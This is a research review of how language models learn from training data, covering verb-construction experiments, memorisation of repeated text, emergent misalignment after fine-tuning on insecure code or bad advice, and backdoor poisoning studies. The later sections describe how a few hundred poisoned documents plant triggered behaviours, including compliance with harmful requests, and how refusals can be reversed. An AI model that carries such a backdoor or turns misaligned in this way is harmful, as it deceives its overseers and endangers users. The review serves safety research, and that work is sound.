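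Another test compared 20 verbs that have one dominant alternative with 20 that do not, matched for overall frequency. In LLaMA-2 7B, the gap was 2.36 bits for the first group and 0.91 bits for the second. Overall frequency cannot explain this difference, but a model that copied how often each verb is used in each way could still have produced it, because the researchers picked the verbs by how lopsided their use was.

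### Shifting a preference by fine-tuning

Guo and colleagues then changed the frequencies by fine-tuning the smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters, on sentences containing ten verbs that moderately prefer the "to" form. Each training set had 500 distinct sentences per verb, built from templates, and training lasted three epochs, giving 1,500 exposures per verb. They repeated each run with five random seeds to vary the chance elements of training.

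| Fine-tuning data | Change in the surprisal gap (bits per word) |
|---|---|
| Conventional form tripled | +0.73 |
| Both forms equally frequent | −0.43 |
| Unconventional form tripled | −0.29 |
| Balanced data for ten other verbs | +0.03 |

The gap started at a little over 0.9 bits in every case. Tripling the conventional form moved it more than twice as far as tripling the unconventional form. The researchers argue that the gap would have moved equally far in both directions if the model had only followed frequencies. They attribute the difference to preemption, in which an established form blocks its rival.

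They also caution that GPT-2's pretraining text already favoured the conventional form, so the first training set strengthened an existing preference while the reversed set had to overcome one. This could explain some of the difference without any blocking.

An existing preference would not obviously have this effect, though. Training steps are larger for examples to which the model assigns low probability, so the reversed set should have had the advantage. The result for equal frequencies is also odd, because neither preemption nor simple frequency obviously predicts it. Tripling the unconventional form of a verb with 70 conventional and 30 unconventional uses would give 70 and 90, which goes past equality, yet the equal data narrowed the gap more.

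The experiment shows that 1,500 exposures can shift a preference with little effect on other verbs, since the gap for verbs outside the training set hardly changed. As Wang and colleagues object, it can't show how the model first acquired the preference, because that happened during pretraining.

### Training from scratch on family conversation

Wang and colleagues trained their own 115-million-parameter models for three epochs on the 26 million words of family conversation in which they had counted "laugh". They reduced every word to its basic form, so "laughed" and "laughing" both counted as "laugh".

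The researchers studied six verbs, "go", "laugh", "cry", "sleep", "sneeze" and "smile", and made two versions of the corpus for each. For "laugh", they removed all 99 examples of the competing form, "make someone laugh", from one version and 99 other uses, such as "he laughed", from the other. Both versions kept 1,682 uses of the verb.

Entrenchment implies that only a verb's total frequency matters, so both models should assign "Tommy laughed Mary" an equally low probability. If preemption is right, the probability should be lower in the model whose training data kept the competing form. To test this, the researchers trained 60 models, one for each combination of six verbs, two versions and five random seeds.

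They first confirmed that a model trained on the whole corpus had learned the restriction. For all six verbs, the error had a higher surprisal than sentences like "Tommy made Mary laugh". The pattern was reversed for verbs like "hit", which normally take an object, so the model did not simply prefer sentences with "make".

The main result went against preemption. For most of the verbs, keeping the competing form made the error *more* probable.

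Wang and colleagues suggest that the models had learned how similar the two constructions are. People say both "boil the water" and "get the water to boil", and "melt", "move" and "grow" work the same way. A model that has learned this connection will treat "make Mary laugh" as evidence that "laugh Mary" is also possible. Children make much the same generalisation when they say "Don't giggle me".

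The models did avoid these errors overall, so they must have learned to do so from something else. That might have been entrenchment, but the experiment cannot show this because both versions of the corpus contain the same number of uses.

The researchers also removed the competing construction for every verb at once (7,452 uses) and compared the result with removing the same number of other uses at random. This time the error was less probable when the construction stayed in, as expected from preemption, though the effect was weak. The effect was about as strong for most verbs when they removed the construction only from the 174 verbs that do not normally take an object. Models may therefore pool evidence across verbs, whereas most accounts of preemption in people treat each verb separately.

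To observe the effect during training, the researchers measured surprisal before and after the model trained on each batch containing a competing form. Preemption predicts that the competing sentence should become more likely and the error less likely. Instead, the two likelihoods tended to rise and fall together. This is suggestive evidence against preemption, but the test sentences share a subject, an object and a verb, so anything else in the batch that involved those words would also have changed both likelihoods.

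There are other reasons to be cautious about the results for single verbs. "Make someone smile" occurs only 15 times in the corpus, or 45 exposures over three epochs. When the researchers repeated the experiment with ordinary word endings and a vocabulary of word pieces, the effects for "smile" and "sneeze" switched to the direction preemption predicts. They also counted "let someone go" as a competing form, as well as "make someone go". Letting is not the same as causing, so by Goldberg's definition many of the sentences they removed might not have been competitors.

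Misra and Kim (2024), in *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models*, found a similar effect with a different method. They took small models trained on speech to children and taught each one an invented verb, "pilked", from one short example. They then measured the probability of sentences like "I pilked you a present". The models assigned these sentences a higher probability after learning the verb in the "to" form, as in "I pilked a present to you", than after learning it in the form being tested.

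The word order of the examples also mattered. English speakers tend to put short and familiar things first, so "Jenny pilked it to a boy with blue pants" sounds natural. The models extended the verb to the other form more readily after sentences like this one than after sentences in a less natural order.

That fits Goldberg's definition fairly well, because choosing the "to" form is evidence against the other form only when the other form would also have suited the context. The experiment does not rule out the simpler explanation that awkward sentences are poor examples to learn a verb from.

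### Should the measure include one form or both?

Guo and colleagues measure the gap between the two forms, while Wang and colleagues measure the error by itself. This can reverse the conclusion, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a researcher trains a model on more sentences like "donated the painting to the museum" and then finds that the gap has grown by 0.7 bits per word. At least three different things could have happened:

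| | Surprisal of the conventional form | Surprisal of the error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| The error became less likely | 5.0 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Only the conventional form changed | 4.3 | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| Both became more likely | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.7 |

The model has learned to avoid the error, in the sense that Wang and colleagues care about, only if the error became less likely. In the last row, training made the error more likely. The gap of +0.73 that Guo and colleagues found could have come from any of these cases, and 1,500 exposures to the conventional form presumably made that form more likely.

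Wang and colleagues checked how much this matters by measuring the gap in their own models. By this measure, "go", "laugh" and "sneeze" appeared to show preemption, even though keeping the competing form had made the error more likely, because it had raised the likelihood of the competing form even more.

The gap is still useful because the probability of a sentence depends partly on how likely the model is to produce anything on that subject. After training on a lot of text about museums, the model is more likely to produce any sentence about museums, including the ungrammatical ones. The gap cancels out this effect and shows which of the two forms the model would use if it used either. In a six-word sentence, a gap of 1.0 bit per word gives odds of 64 to one in favour of the conventional form, and a gap of 1.7 gives about 1,200 to one. The odds are the same in all three cases in the table.

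Measuring the error alone can also be misleading, as Leong and Linzen (2024) show with English passives in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*. "One hour was lasted by the meeting" is wrong, and they tested whether models learn this from how often a verb occurs in the active. They added an invented verb, used only in the active, to a corpus of 100 million words and varied its number of uses from none to 2,000.

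As the number of active uses rose, test sentences with the verb became more probable because the models were learning the word. After about 1,000 uses, these sentences were as probable as the same sentences with real verbs. Meanwhile, the gap between active and passive grew. Measured by the passive sentences alone, training on the active had made the error more acceptable, even though the wider gap meant that the models now preferred the active more strongly.

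Wang and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they train their two models on versions of the corpus that contain the verb equally often. Measuring the error alone is therefore the better choice for their experiment, though it would be a poor choice for Leong and Linzen's.

Leong and Linzen describe their result as support for entrenchment, but it does not separate entrenchment from preemption. Someone who says "the thief robbed the store" could usually have said "the store was robbed by the thief", so the active sentences count as evidence under both hypotheses. In another experiment, they cut the passive uses of "drop" from 1,146 to 18 to match the ratio of active to passive uses for "last". The gap grew, as it did for all 12 pairs of verbs they tried, but "drop" still did not become as bad in the passive as "last", so frequency seems to be only part of what the models had learned.

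When developers train a model to stop giving a harmful answer, a wider gap in likelihood between the good and harmful answers could likewise mean only that the good answer has become more likely.

### Familiar words and invented ones

People sometimes apply a restriction to a word they have never encountered, as adults in Boyd and Goldberg's study did when they avoided "the ablim pig". Bonial and colleagues gave seven models a similar task. They took 40 test items with adjectives like "asleep", matched each with an ordinary adjective with a similar meaning, such as "sleeping", and made a second set with invented words such as "asneld" and "blelming". Most of the models had to choose between phrasings such as "the asneld cat" and "the cat that was asneld".

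The table gives the share of cases in which the adjective went before the noun, for people and three of the models:

| | Familiar, like "asleep" | Familiar, ordinary | Invented, like "asneld" | Invented, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 78% | 62% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.5% | 95% | 75% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.5% | 97.5% | 80% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.5% | 85% | 42.5% | 50% |

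With familiar words, these models avoided "the asleep cat" about as much as people do. With invented words, the difference nearly vanished, and for GPT-5.4 it was slightly reversed. Yet when the researchers asked the models to sort the invented adjectives into the two classes, the models were right almost every time.

The same models did better at coercion, which means reinterpreting a word so that it fits its sentence. In "he sipped the glempkit", a reader who knows that a glempkit is a container will understand that he sipped what was in it. People chose this sentence over a stranger one, in which someone chipped a substance, 94% of the time. The rate was 85% for Qwen3-32B, 75% for GPT-5.4, and between 49% and 65% for the smaller models.

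Bonial and colleagues attribute the difference to what the text contains. A model can use the clash between "sipped" and a container because it is visible in the sentence, but nothing in a text marks the phrases its writers avoided.

This is a reasonable account, but their conclusion that models "do not preempt" goes further than the experiment supports. The models had never seen "asneld" in any sentence, so no competing form could have preempted anything. The experiment tests whether a model extends a known restriction to new members of a class. People do this only moderately, with a difference of 26 percentage points for invented words compared with 58 for familiar ones. The comparison between people and models is also loose, because the people described scenes in their own words while most of the models picked from two options.

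The choice of measure caused problems here too. For two of the models, the researchers picked whichever sentence had lower surprisal. With familiar words, "the cat that was asleep" and "the cat that was sleeping" each nearly always had lower surprisal than its alternative, so the models seemed to have no restriction at all. The restriction appeared only when the researchers compared the sizes of the differences in surprisal.

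The three studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Models clearly learn which forms familiar words usually take, and extra training on one form strengthens their preference for it. There is little evidence so far that training on the competing form of a verb makes the error itself less likely. The most direct test found the opposite, though in small models and sometimes from only a few dozen sentences.

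### An experiment that could settle it

A better test would train models from scratch and use an invented verb. Deleting sentences with real verbs is less reliable, because a model can learn about a construction from sentences that do not contain it. In *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) removed sentences like "gave the dog a bone" and "gave a bone to the dog" from 88 million words of text. Models trained on the remaining text still preferred whichever form put the shorter phrase first. When the researchers rearranged that text so that long phrases came first, the preference gradually disappeared.

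Suppose the invented verb is "dax", meaning to make a certain noise. One group of models would train on "the clown made the baby dax", in situations where "the clown daxed the baby" would have meant the same thing. A second group would train on "the baby daxed". A third would train on "the clown let the baby dax", which has almost the same grammar as the first sentence but a different meaning. All three groups would get the same number of distinct sentences and the same number of exposures, and the experimenters would repeat everything with, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 sentences.

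They would then measure the probabilities of "the clown daxed the baby" and "the clown made the baby dax" separately. They would also need a sentence that is wrong for an unrelated reason, such as "the clown daxed that it was raining". If this became more likely too, the models would just be giving the word a higher probability in any sentence.

Preemption predicts that "the clown daxed the baby" will be least likely after "made the baby dax". Entrenchment predicts that all three kinds of sentence will reduce its likelihood equally, and that the reduction will grow with the number of sentences. If Wang and colleagues are right about similarity, "made the baby dax" will make "the clown daxed the baby" more likely, and this effect should shrink when the experimenters remove verbs like "boil" and "melt" from the rest of the corpus.

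The same made-up verb, "dax", would also help test the fine-tuning result. Pretraining cannot have favoured either form of a word that did not exist, so Guo and colleagues would have a much stronger case if tripling the frequency of one form still had more effect than tripling that of the other. Adults could also learn "dax" from the same sentences, so the model could be compared directly with people.

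These experiments would take less than six days on a single graphics processor. Three kinds of sentence, three quantities, two versions of the surrounding corpus and five random seeds make 90 training runs, and each of Wang and colleagues' runs took about an hour and a half on one processor.

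## What does repeating an example do that a new example does not?

Researchers can separate the effects of repetition and variety by training one language model on fifty copies of a sentence and another on fifty different sentences. The best-established effect of repetition is that the model learns to reproduce the sentence word for word. The effect on behaviour is harder to predict. For one kind of task, a few hundred repeated examples have worked better than tens of thousands of new ones, and the evidence on harmful behaviour is mixed.

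### Testing whether a model has memorised a text

Verbatim memorisation means a model can reproduce a passage of its training text exactly. The usual test gives the model the start of a passage and lets it continue by greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token. In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorization for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) gave models the first 12, 16 or 20 tokens of a passage and counted it as memorised if the model's next 20 tokens matched the training text.

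Because the match has to be exact, gradual learning can look like a sudden jump. Suppose a model's top choice is right for 76% of the tokens in its training text, and its errors are independent. It will get 20 tokens in a row right only 0.4% of the time. If its top choice is right for 92% of tokens, that rises to 19% of the time, and at 98% it rises to 67%.

Carlini and colleagues found in 2022 that models memorise more when a text has more duplicates, the model is larger and the prompt is longer (recounted in Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026, *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*). In the same year, Hernandez and colleagues reported that repeating even a small share of the data many times can damage a model. Findings like these led developers to remove duplicates from pretraining text and to treat repetition as something to avoid.

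Later work softened this view. According to *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (Zuo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over the same pretraining text were almost as good as new text, and that further passes helped less and less. The diminishing benefit is unsurprising, since a model learns little more from an example it already predicts well.

### How many copies does it take?

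Fine-tuning sets are small, and developers often train on them several times. Slack and Al Moubayed fine-tuned models with 1.4 billion to 70 billion parameters on up to 5,000 examples for up to eight epochs. Memorisation rose sharply in the first few epochs, often before the model reached its best performance on the task, so stopping training at its best performance often does not prevent memorisation.

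Larger models memorised more. Pythia 2.8B memorised 12.2% of examples, Pythia 12B memorised 21.8% and Llama 3 70B memorised 25.7%. The two Pythia models had the same pretraining data and settings, so the difference between them is good evidence that size affects memorisation.

Models usually reproduced fragments of four to six tokens from a passage before they could reproduce all of it. Slack and Al Moubayed therefore stopped training when the overlap between a model's output and the training text passed a threshold. This cut Pythia 12B's memorisation rate to 9.8%, but left its task performance about eight percentage points below its best.

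That study repeated every example the same number of times. Noor and colleagues varied the number. They put each of 800 email addresses and phone numbers into the fine-tuning data 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times, alongside 75,000 other examples. Training lasted up to three epochs, so ten copies could mean 30 exposures. They then gave the model the text just before each address or number and checked whether it could fill in the rest.

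LLaMA-3.2-1B reproduced 16% of the details that had five copies, 64% of those with ten and 95% of those with twenty. Gemma-3-1B, a model of about the same size, reproduced almost none of those with ten copies, 8% of those with twenty and 62% of those with fifty. The number of copies a model needs therefore varies, even for one kind of text and models of about the same size.

Each group contained different addresses and numbers, and some might have been easier to memorise than others. To check this, the researchers trained Gemma-2-2B on the same 50 details, varying how often each one appeared. The model reproduced none of them when each appeared once, 36% when each appeared five times, 90% at ten times and 98% at fifty.

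The study also tested ways to limit memorisation. Gradient clipping caps how much any single example can change the weights. With clipping, LLaMA-3.2-1B needed 50 copies instead of ten before it reproduced at least half of the details. But Gemma-3-1B reproduced more of the details at 50 copies with clipping (83%) than without it (62%). When random noise was added to the clipped updates, none of the four models reproduced anything in 9,600 attempts. However, LLaMA's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 81% with clipping alone to 47% with added noise.

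Repetition is the natural way to teach a model a phone number, because other people's numbers don't help predict it. But examples of refusing dangerous requests have something in common, which a model could learn from many different examples.

### Forgetting and relearning

A repeat can become useful again once the model has forgotten the text. Zuo and colleagues measured how quickly a model with 100 million parameters forgets by comparing its loss on text it had trained on earlier with its loss on text it had never seen. The advantage on the earlier text was largest after about 150 million tokens of further training, and most of it disappeared between one and five billion tokens.

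They then trained models on repeated sets of different sizes. When the set contained four billion tokens, the model had largely forgotten each text by the time it was repeated, and its loss on held-out text fell as fast as it did with new data. Models trained on small sets quickly overfitted, meaning they kept improving on their training text while getting worse on other text.

Another experiment used 800 million tokens of mathematics. The model's score on a mathematics test peaked after about 30 passes when a small amount of web text was mixed in, and after about 175 when the amounts of mathematics and web text were equal. If larger models forget at a similar rate, repeated passes over a fine-tuning set of a few million tokens would return to each example long before the model had forgotten it.

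Individual passages can stay memorised much longer than the average. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, tracked passages that two models had been trained on only once in pretraining. To exclude simple text, such as repeated patterns, they kept only passages that a compression program could not shrink by more than a fifth. At each snapshot, they gave the model 32 tokens of a passage and counted the edits needed to turn the next 64 tokens it generated into the original text.

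The number of edits went up and down between snapshots but showed no overall trend. The model memorised passages about as often as it forgot them, even though it did not train on them again. Some passages needed more than 50 edits at training step 10,000 but fewer than ten at some point in the next 10,000 steps.

Duan and colleagues call these latent memories. They suspected that later training changed the weights at random and sometimes brought a passage back by chance. To test this, they made 200 copies of the model from step 10,000, added a little random noise to the weights of each, and took the best continuation. This recovered many latent passages. It did not work for passages that the model had never appeared to memorise or had not yet seen, so the noise was not producing the text by luck. Taking 200 samples from the original model at each of four levels of randomness did not recover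 the latent passages.

It is less certain that the model was trained on each passage only once. Two of the researchers' printed examples are an automated reply from a chat channel and a website disclaimer, and text like this tends to appear in many slightly different versions. The researchers removed passages that shared 30 or more tokens in a row with other training text, but this would miss reworded or shorter copies.

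The latent passages had lower surprisal than passages the model had not memorised, so a developer could detect them without altering the weights. Surprisal is less useful for predicting exactly what a model will reveal. In Noor and colleagues' study, a score based on surprisal was only moderately good at ranking details that models reproduced above details they did not (0.69, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

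### When 400 examples beat 51,200

*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling* found a case where memorisation went together with learning something general, though memorisation usually sounds like a failure to generalise. The paper fine-tuned base models on worked solutions, each up to 10,000 tokens long, to problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects. It then tested the models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions.

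Every run in the table below made 51,200 updates, each on one example, but the number of distinct solutions varied between runs. The last column shows how often the top choice of one model, Olmo3-7B, matched the next token in its training solutions.

| Epochs | Distinct solutions | Olmo3-7B score | Qwen3-8B score | Qwen3-4B score | Olmo3-7B training tokens correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% | 75.7% |
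| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% | 84.1% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% | 92.2% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% | 98.0% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% | 100.0% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% | 100.0% |

Olmo3-7B scored more than twice as high after 128 passes over 400 solutions as after one pass over 51,200. The researchers chose the learning rate that worked best for the single pass, so the comparison if anything favoured the single pass. But too much repetition hurt the Qwen models, especially the smaller one, whose score peaked at eight passes.

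The gains from repetition levelled off at about the time a model had memorised its training set. Memorisation depended mostly on the number of epochs. After 16 epochs, Olmo3-7B predicted almost every token of its training solutions correctly, whether it had trained on 200 solutions or 3,200. Its loss on held-out solutions kept rising, so by the usual standard it was overfitting. Yet it solved more new problems and lost less general knowledge than models trained on more data for one epoch.

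Much of the improvement came from models learning to finish their answers. After one epoch, they finished only 24% of the time and otherwise ran until they hit the 30,000-token limit. After 32 epochs, they finished about 89% of the time. On the four-option science questions, Olmo3-7B scored only 11.5% after one epoch, below the 25% expected from guessing.

The rates suggest that about 70% of the answers the model finished after one pass were right, compared with about 44% after 32 epochs. After one pass it probably finished the easier problems, so the higher figure doesn't mean it reasoned better. But the difference suggests that a single pass taught the model less about finishing answers than about solving problems.

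All the runs in the table had 51,200 exposures to a solution that ended properly. The run with 51,200 different solutions was not the best at stopping, as it should have been if variety were what makes a habit general. One possible explanation is that repetition makes a model more confident in its predictions, which might reduce small errors that add up over a long answer. A model with a one in 1,000 chance of going off track at each token will get through 5,000 tokens without doing so only 0.7% of the time. If the chance is one in 10,000, it will succeed 61% of the time. The researchers found that confidence rose with the number of epochs, but they did not test this explanation and say they have not found the cause.

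They suggest that the fine-tuning drew out an ability that the model already had from pretraining. Two of their results support this. Training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones. And with 6,400 updates, the best run on solutions from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters solved 54% of problems in at least one of several attempts, compared with 55% for the best run on solutions from an 8-billion-parameter model. Olmo3-7B is unlikely to have learned its mathematics from such poor examples.

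There are other ways to read these results. A solution can contain many correct steps before it goes wrong, and the wrong solutions probably came from harder problems. The better teacher also had a clear advantage with 25,600 updates, when its best run solved 67% of problems, compared with 50% for the weaker teacher's best run. Still, the explanation accounts for large gains from very few distinct examples better than the idea that the model learned to reason from scratch does.

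This should make a developer careful about judging how well a habit will generalise by the number of distinct examples. It may be weak evidence about refusals, though, because a refusal can be one sentence long, so a model has little opportunity to go wrong while writing it, and the difficult part is recognising which requests to refuse.

### Does emergent misalignment need variety?

Emergent misalignment gives a more direct test for safety, because the harmful behaviour appears on subjects absent from the training data. Betley and colleagues, who first reported it in 2025, compared models trained repeatedly on fewer examples of insecure code with models trained on more distinct examples. For the same amount of training, more distinct examples produced more misalignment.

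We would expect this from a learner that weighs evidence. A single insecure program could be a mistake, but thousands of different ones suggest that whoever wrote them was careless or malicious. A second copy of the same program adds no evidence. However, gradient descent does not directly distinguish a copy from a new example, and keeps adjusting the weights until the model predicts it well.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues found in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) that variety mattered much less with another kind of data, bad career advice. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of it and asked the model 44 questions, ten times each, on subjects from philosophy to medical emergencies. Another model rated more than 95% of the answers acceptable before fine-tuning, and about 45% misaligned after one pass over the whole set.

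A random 5% of the data, or 295 examples, had about the same effect as all 5,900. One pass over only 1%, or 59 examples, produced little misalignment, but the model had hardly started training by then. With 16 examples per batch, the pass took only four updates, and the learning rate was meant to build up over the first ten. The result therefore doesn't show that 59 examples are too few.

The researchers also repeated small sets until the number of updates matched a full run, which takes about 100 passes for 59 examples. They ranked the examples by how much each seemed to contribute to misalignment, estimated by comparing the weight change it would cause with the weight change that would make misaligned answers more likely. Repeating the top 1% produced most of the misalignment of the full set, while repeating the bottom 1% produced very little.

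In one of the examples ranked most influential, a paralegal who wanted to learn programming was advised to study outdated languages or get a certificate in typewriting. In one of the least influential, an engineer with 14 years of experience was advised to take a beginners' course. The influential examples tended to be more obviously wrong and more confident, but the researchers found that these qualities explained only part of the difference in influence.

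Fifty-nine distinct examples can therefore be enough, if they are the right ones. We can't tell from this experiment what 59 random examples would do, which would be the fairest comparison with Betley and colleagues' result. The type of data may also matter, because bad career advice is already close to the harmful answers the test measures, while a model could learn to write insecure code without changing how it answers other questions.

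A large replication with insecure code supports this. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on 5,400 distinct examples for one epoch and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became reliably more misaligned than their copies. Training on bad advice, in contrast, affected every model Paulo and colleagues tried, including some with only about one billion parameters.

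In the models that became misaligned, the effect appeared late in learning to write insecure code. On average, they had made 93% of their progress on that task by the last snapshot with no detectable difference in alignment. In DeepSeek-V3.1, that snapshot came at step 8 of about 40, after roughly 1,000 examples. Schreiber and Goldstein call this overtraining, but they do not mean repetition, since the model saw each example only once. New examples continued to change its behaviour outside the task after it had largely mastered the task itself. Some misalignment may have begun earlier, because a test based on 720 answers per model could have missed a small difference.

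Repeating the same data seems to add little misalignment once it has appeared. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), supervised fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B gave average misalignment rates of 31.9%, 33.0% and 33.5% after one, two and three epochs. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that misalignment generally rises as the loss on the training data falls. Extra epochs normally lower that loss further, so the small increase in the first study suggests that misalignment does not keep rising indefinitely as loss falls.

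Repetition can matter more when a defence is holding misalignment back. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a defence that constrains some of the model's internal features during fine-tuning. It worked for one epoch, but misalignment returned when training continued. Testing a defence after only one epoch may therefore overstate its strength.

### Repeated phrases and varied patterns

Linguists often connect token frequency with how firmly a speaker knows a word or phrase, and type frequency with how readily speakers extend a pattern to new words. English speakers keep "went" as an irregular past tense because they use it so often, and they add "-ed" to new verbs because it occurs with many different ones.

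The first half of this comparison works well for language models. A model is more likely to reproduce a string the more often it sees it, and the results with phone numbers show how steep the increase can be. The second half works only sometimes. Training on more distinct examples of insecure code led to more misalignment, but a small, well-chosen set of bad advice was enough to cause it. In the reasoning study, repeating a smaller set of solutions worked better than training on a larger one.

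The difference probably comes from what a model has learned before fine-tuning. A child who hears a new construction has to work out what it means and which verbs it allows. A pretrained model has already been trained on good and bad advice, and on long solutions that come to an end. A few examples may be enough to make it favour one of these, and repeating them can strengthen that tendency. Variety should matter more when the examples fit more than one pattern. If all the refusals in a training set concern explosives, for example, the model could learn to refuse any question about explosives or any dangerous request, and repeating those refusals would not determine which it learns.

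A training set can also pair varied requests with a single reply. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) argue in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* that this makes the behaviour easier to reverse. When later training uses a different reply, each step lowers the scores of the model's current replies in proportion to their probabilities. If the model always refuses in the same words, that refusal gets the full reduction, whereas ten equally likely refusals would each get a tenth of it.

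In the simplest version of their theory, the pull away from refusing is proportional to

P(refusal) × (p₁² + p₂² + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the different refusals. With one fixed refusal, the sum in brackets is 1. With ten equally common ones, it is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, so the pull is a tenth as strong. Huang and colleagues varied the diversity of the data in controlled experiments on safety training, and the results were consistent with the prediction that less varied data makes alignment reverse more strongly. The real difference is probably smaller than tenfold, because the simple version treats the refusals as unrelated, whereas a training step that makes "I can't help with that" less likely will also affect "I'm unable to help with that".

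## How many examples does it take to plant a new behaviour?

Researchers have planted hidden behaviours in language models with as few as ten poisoned examples, but in other experiments several hundred were too few. The number needed depends on the behaviour, the model and the training settings, and surprisingly little on how much clean data surrounds the poisoned examples.

Backdoors are a good case for counting how many examples it takes to plant a behaviour, because the model does not have the behaviour beforehand and the trigger usually has no prior meaning. If the model responds to the trigger after training, it learned to do so from the poisoned examples.

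### Why researchers expected a share to matter

Until recently, researchers who poisoned pretraining data usually measured the poison as a percentage. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, who poisoned 0.1% of the training text for models of every size. The reasoning is that clean text dilutes the poison, much as one dishonest review matters less among thousands than among ten.

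If an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, large models would be hard to poison. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with 13 billion parameters needs 260 billion tokens. If the required share were 0.1%, the attacker would need 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used.

The share of altered examples matters in some simple models. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) analysed a classifier that sorts inputs into two classes. An attacker adds a trigger of strength α to a share π of the examples in one class. If the classifier can only take a weighted sum of its inputs, the attack's success depends on π × α², so an attacker who cuts the share to a hundredth needs a trigger ten times as strong to get the same effect. If it can also learn a new feature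 that detects the trigger, success depends on π × α⁴, and the trigger needs to be only about three times as strong.

Seddik and Seddik offer this as a mechanism consistent with results on language models. It helps explain why a tiny share can be enough, but not why the number of examples needed would stay constant. In their formula, if the trigger's strength is fixed, adding clean data lowers the share and makes the attack less successful.

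### The same 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues tested the assumption by pretraining 72 models from scratch. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. For each of these eight combinations of model size and amount of text, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data, and ran each setup with three random seeds.

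The researchers trained the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. They chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests can be measured only after the model has learned to refuse them. They measured gibberish by its perplexity. A perplexity of 50 means the text is as unpredictable as a series of choices among 50 equally likely tokens. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

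The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250, when the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The table shows how small a share of the training data that was. Its last column comes from graphs published by Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

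| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Poisoned documents seen when gibberish appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 150–250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 100–200 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 100–125 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 100–125 |

The share of poisoned documents in the largest model's training data was about a twentieth of that in the smallest model's, but the largest model did not need more of them to learn the behaviour. If anything, it needed fewer. The 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models also learned the behaviour after about the same number of poisoned documents whether they had half the usual amount of clean text, the usual amount or twice as much.

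Training on 250 poisoned documents worked, but the true minimum could be lower. The researchers tested no number between 100 and 250, and the two largest models began to produce gibberish soon after their hundredth poisoned document, so the runs with 100 documents may have ended just before the behaviour appeared.

Each model trained on each poisoned document once, so the number of distinct examples equalled the number of exposures. The experiment can't show whether 25 documents repeated ten times would have worked as well.

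### Does it matter how the examples are spaced?

To study spacing, Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining Pythia 6.9B, an open model, from a published snapshot taken halfway through its training. The behaviour was the switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples in a batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such a batch occurred (every step, every second step or every fifth step).

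In one set of runs, the share of poisoned data ranged from 0.1% to 5%, or from about 300 to about 15,000 poisoned examples over 300 steps of 1,024 examples each. Attack success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen so far. Attacks succeeded at similar rates on models that had seen the same number, even if one had trained on far more clean text.

The frequency of poisoned batches made little difference, but packing more poisoned examples into each batch made them less effective. Souly and colleagues conjecture that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on the pattern to learn it. When 10% of each poisoned batch is poisoned, 1,024 poisoned examples are spread over ten steps, but at 50% they are spread over only two. Each step computes the gradients for the whole batch from the same weights, so what the model learns from one example can't affect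 what it learns from another in that batch.

Another of their experiments fits this conjecture. They trained three snapshots of Pythia, from early, middle and late in its original training, on up to ten batches made up entirely of poisoned examples. All three switched languages reliably after four batches. That is about 4,000 poisoned examples but only four training steps, whereas 250 scattered documents were enough to teach the gibberish. The comparison is loose because the behaviours differ and the Pythia test used the lowest learning rate in that model's training schedule. But it suggests that the number of examples is a poor guide to their effect when they are packed into a few batches.

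In the main pretraining runs, poisoned documents were so rare that nearly every one must have been the only one in its batch. The number of poisoned documents was therefore almost the same as the number of training steps that included one, so those runs can't show which of the two matters.

### The count in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues next fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that it complied with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. They used between 1,000 and 100,000 training examples in total and ran each setting five times. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data. They summarised the results with an equation

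attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

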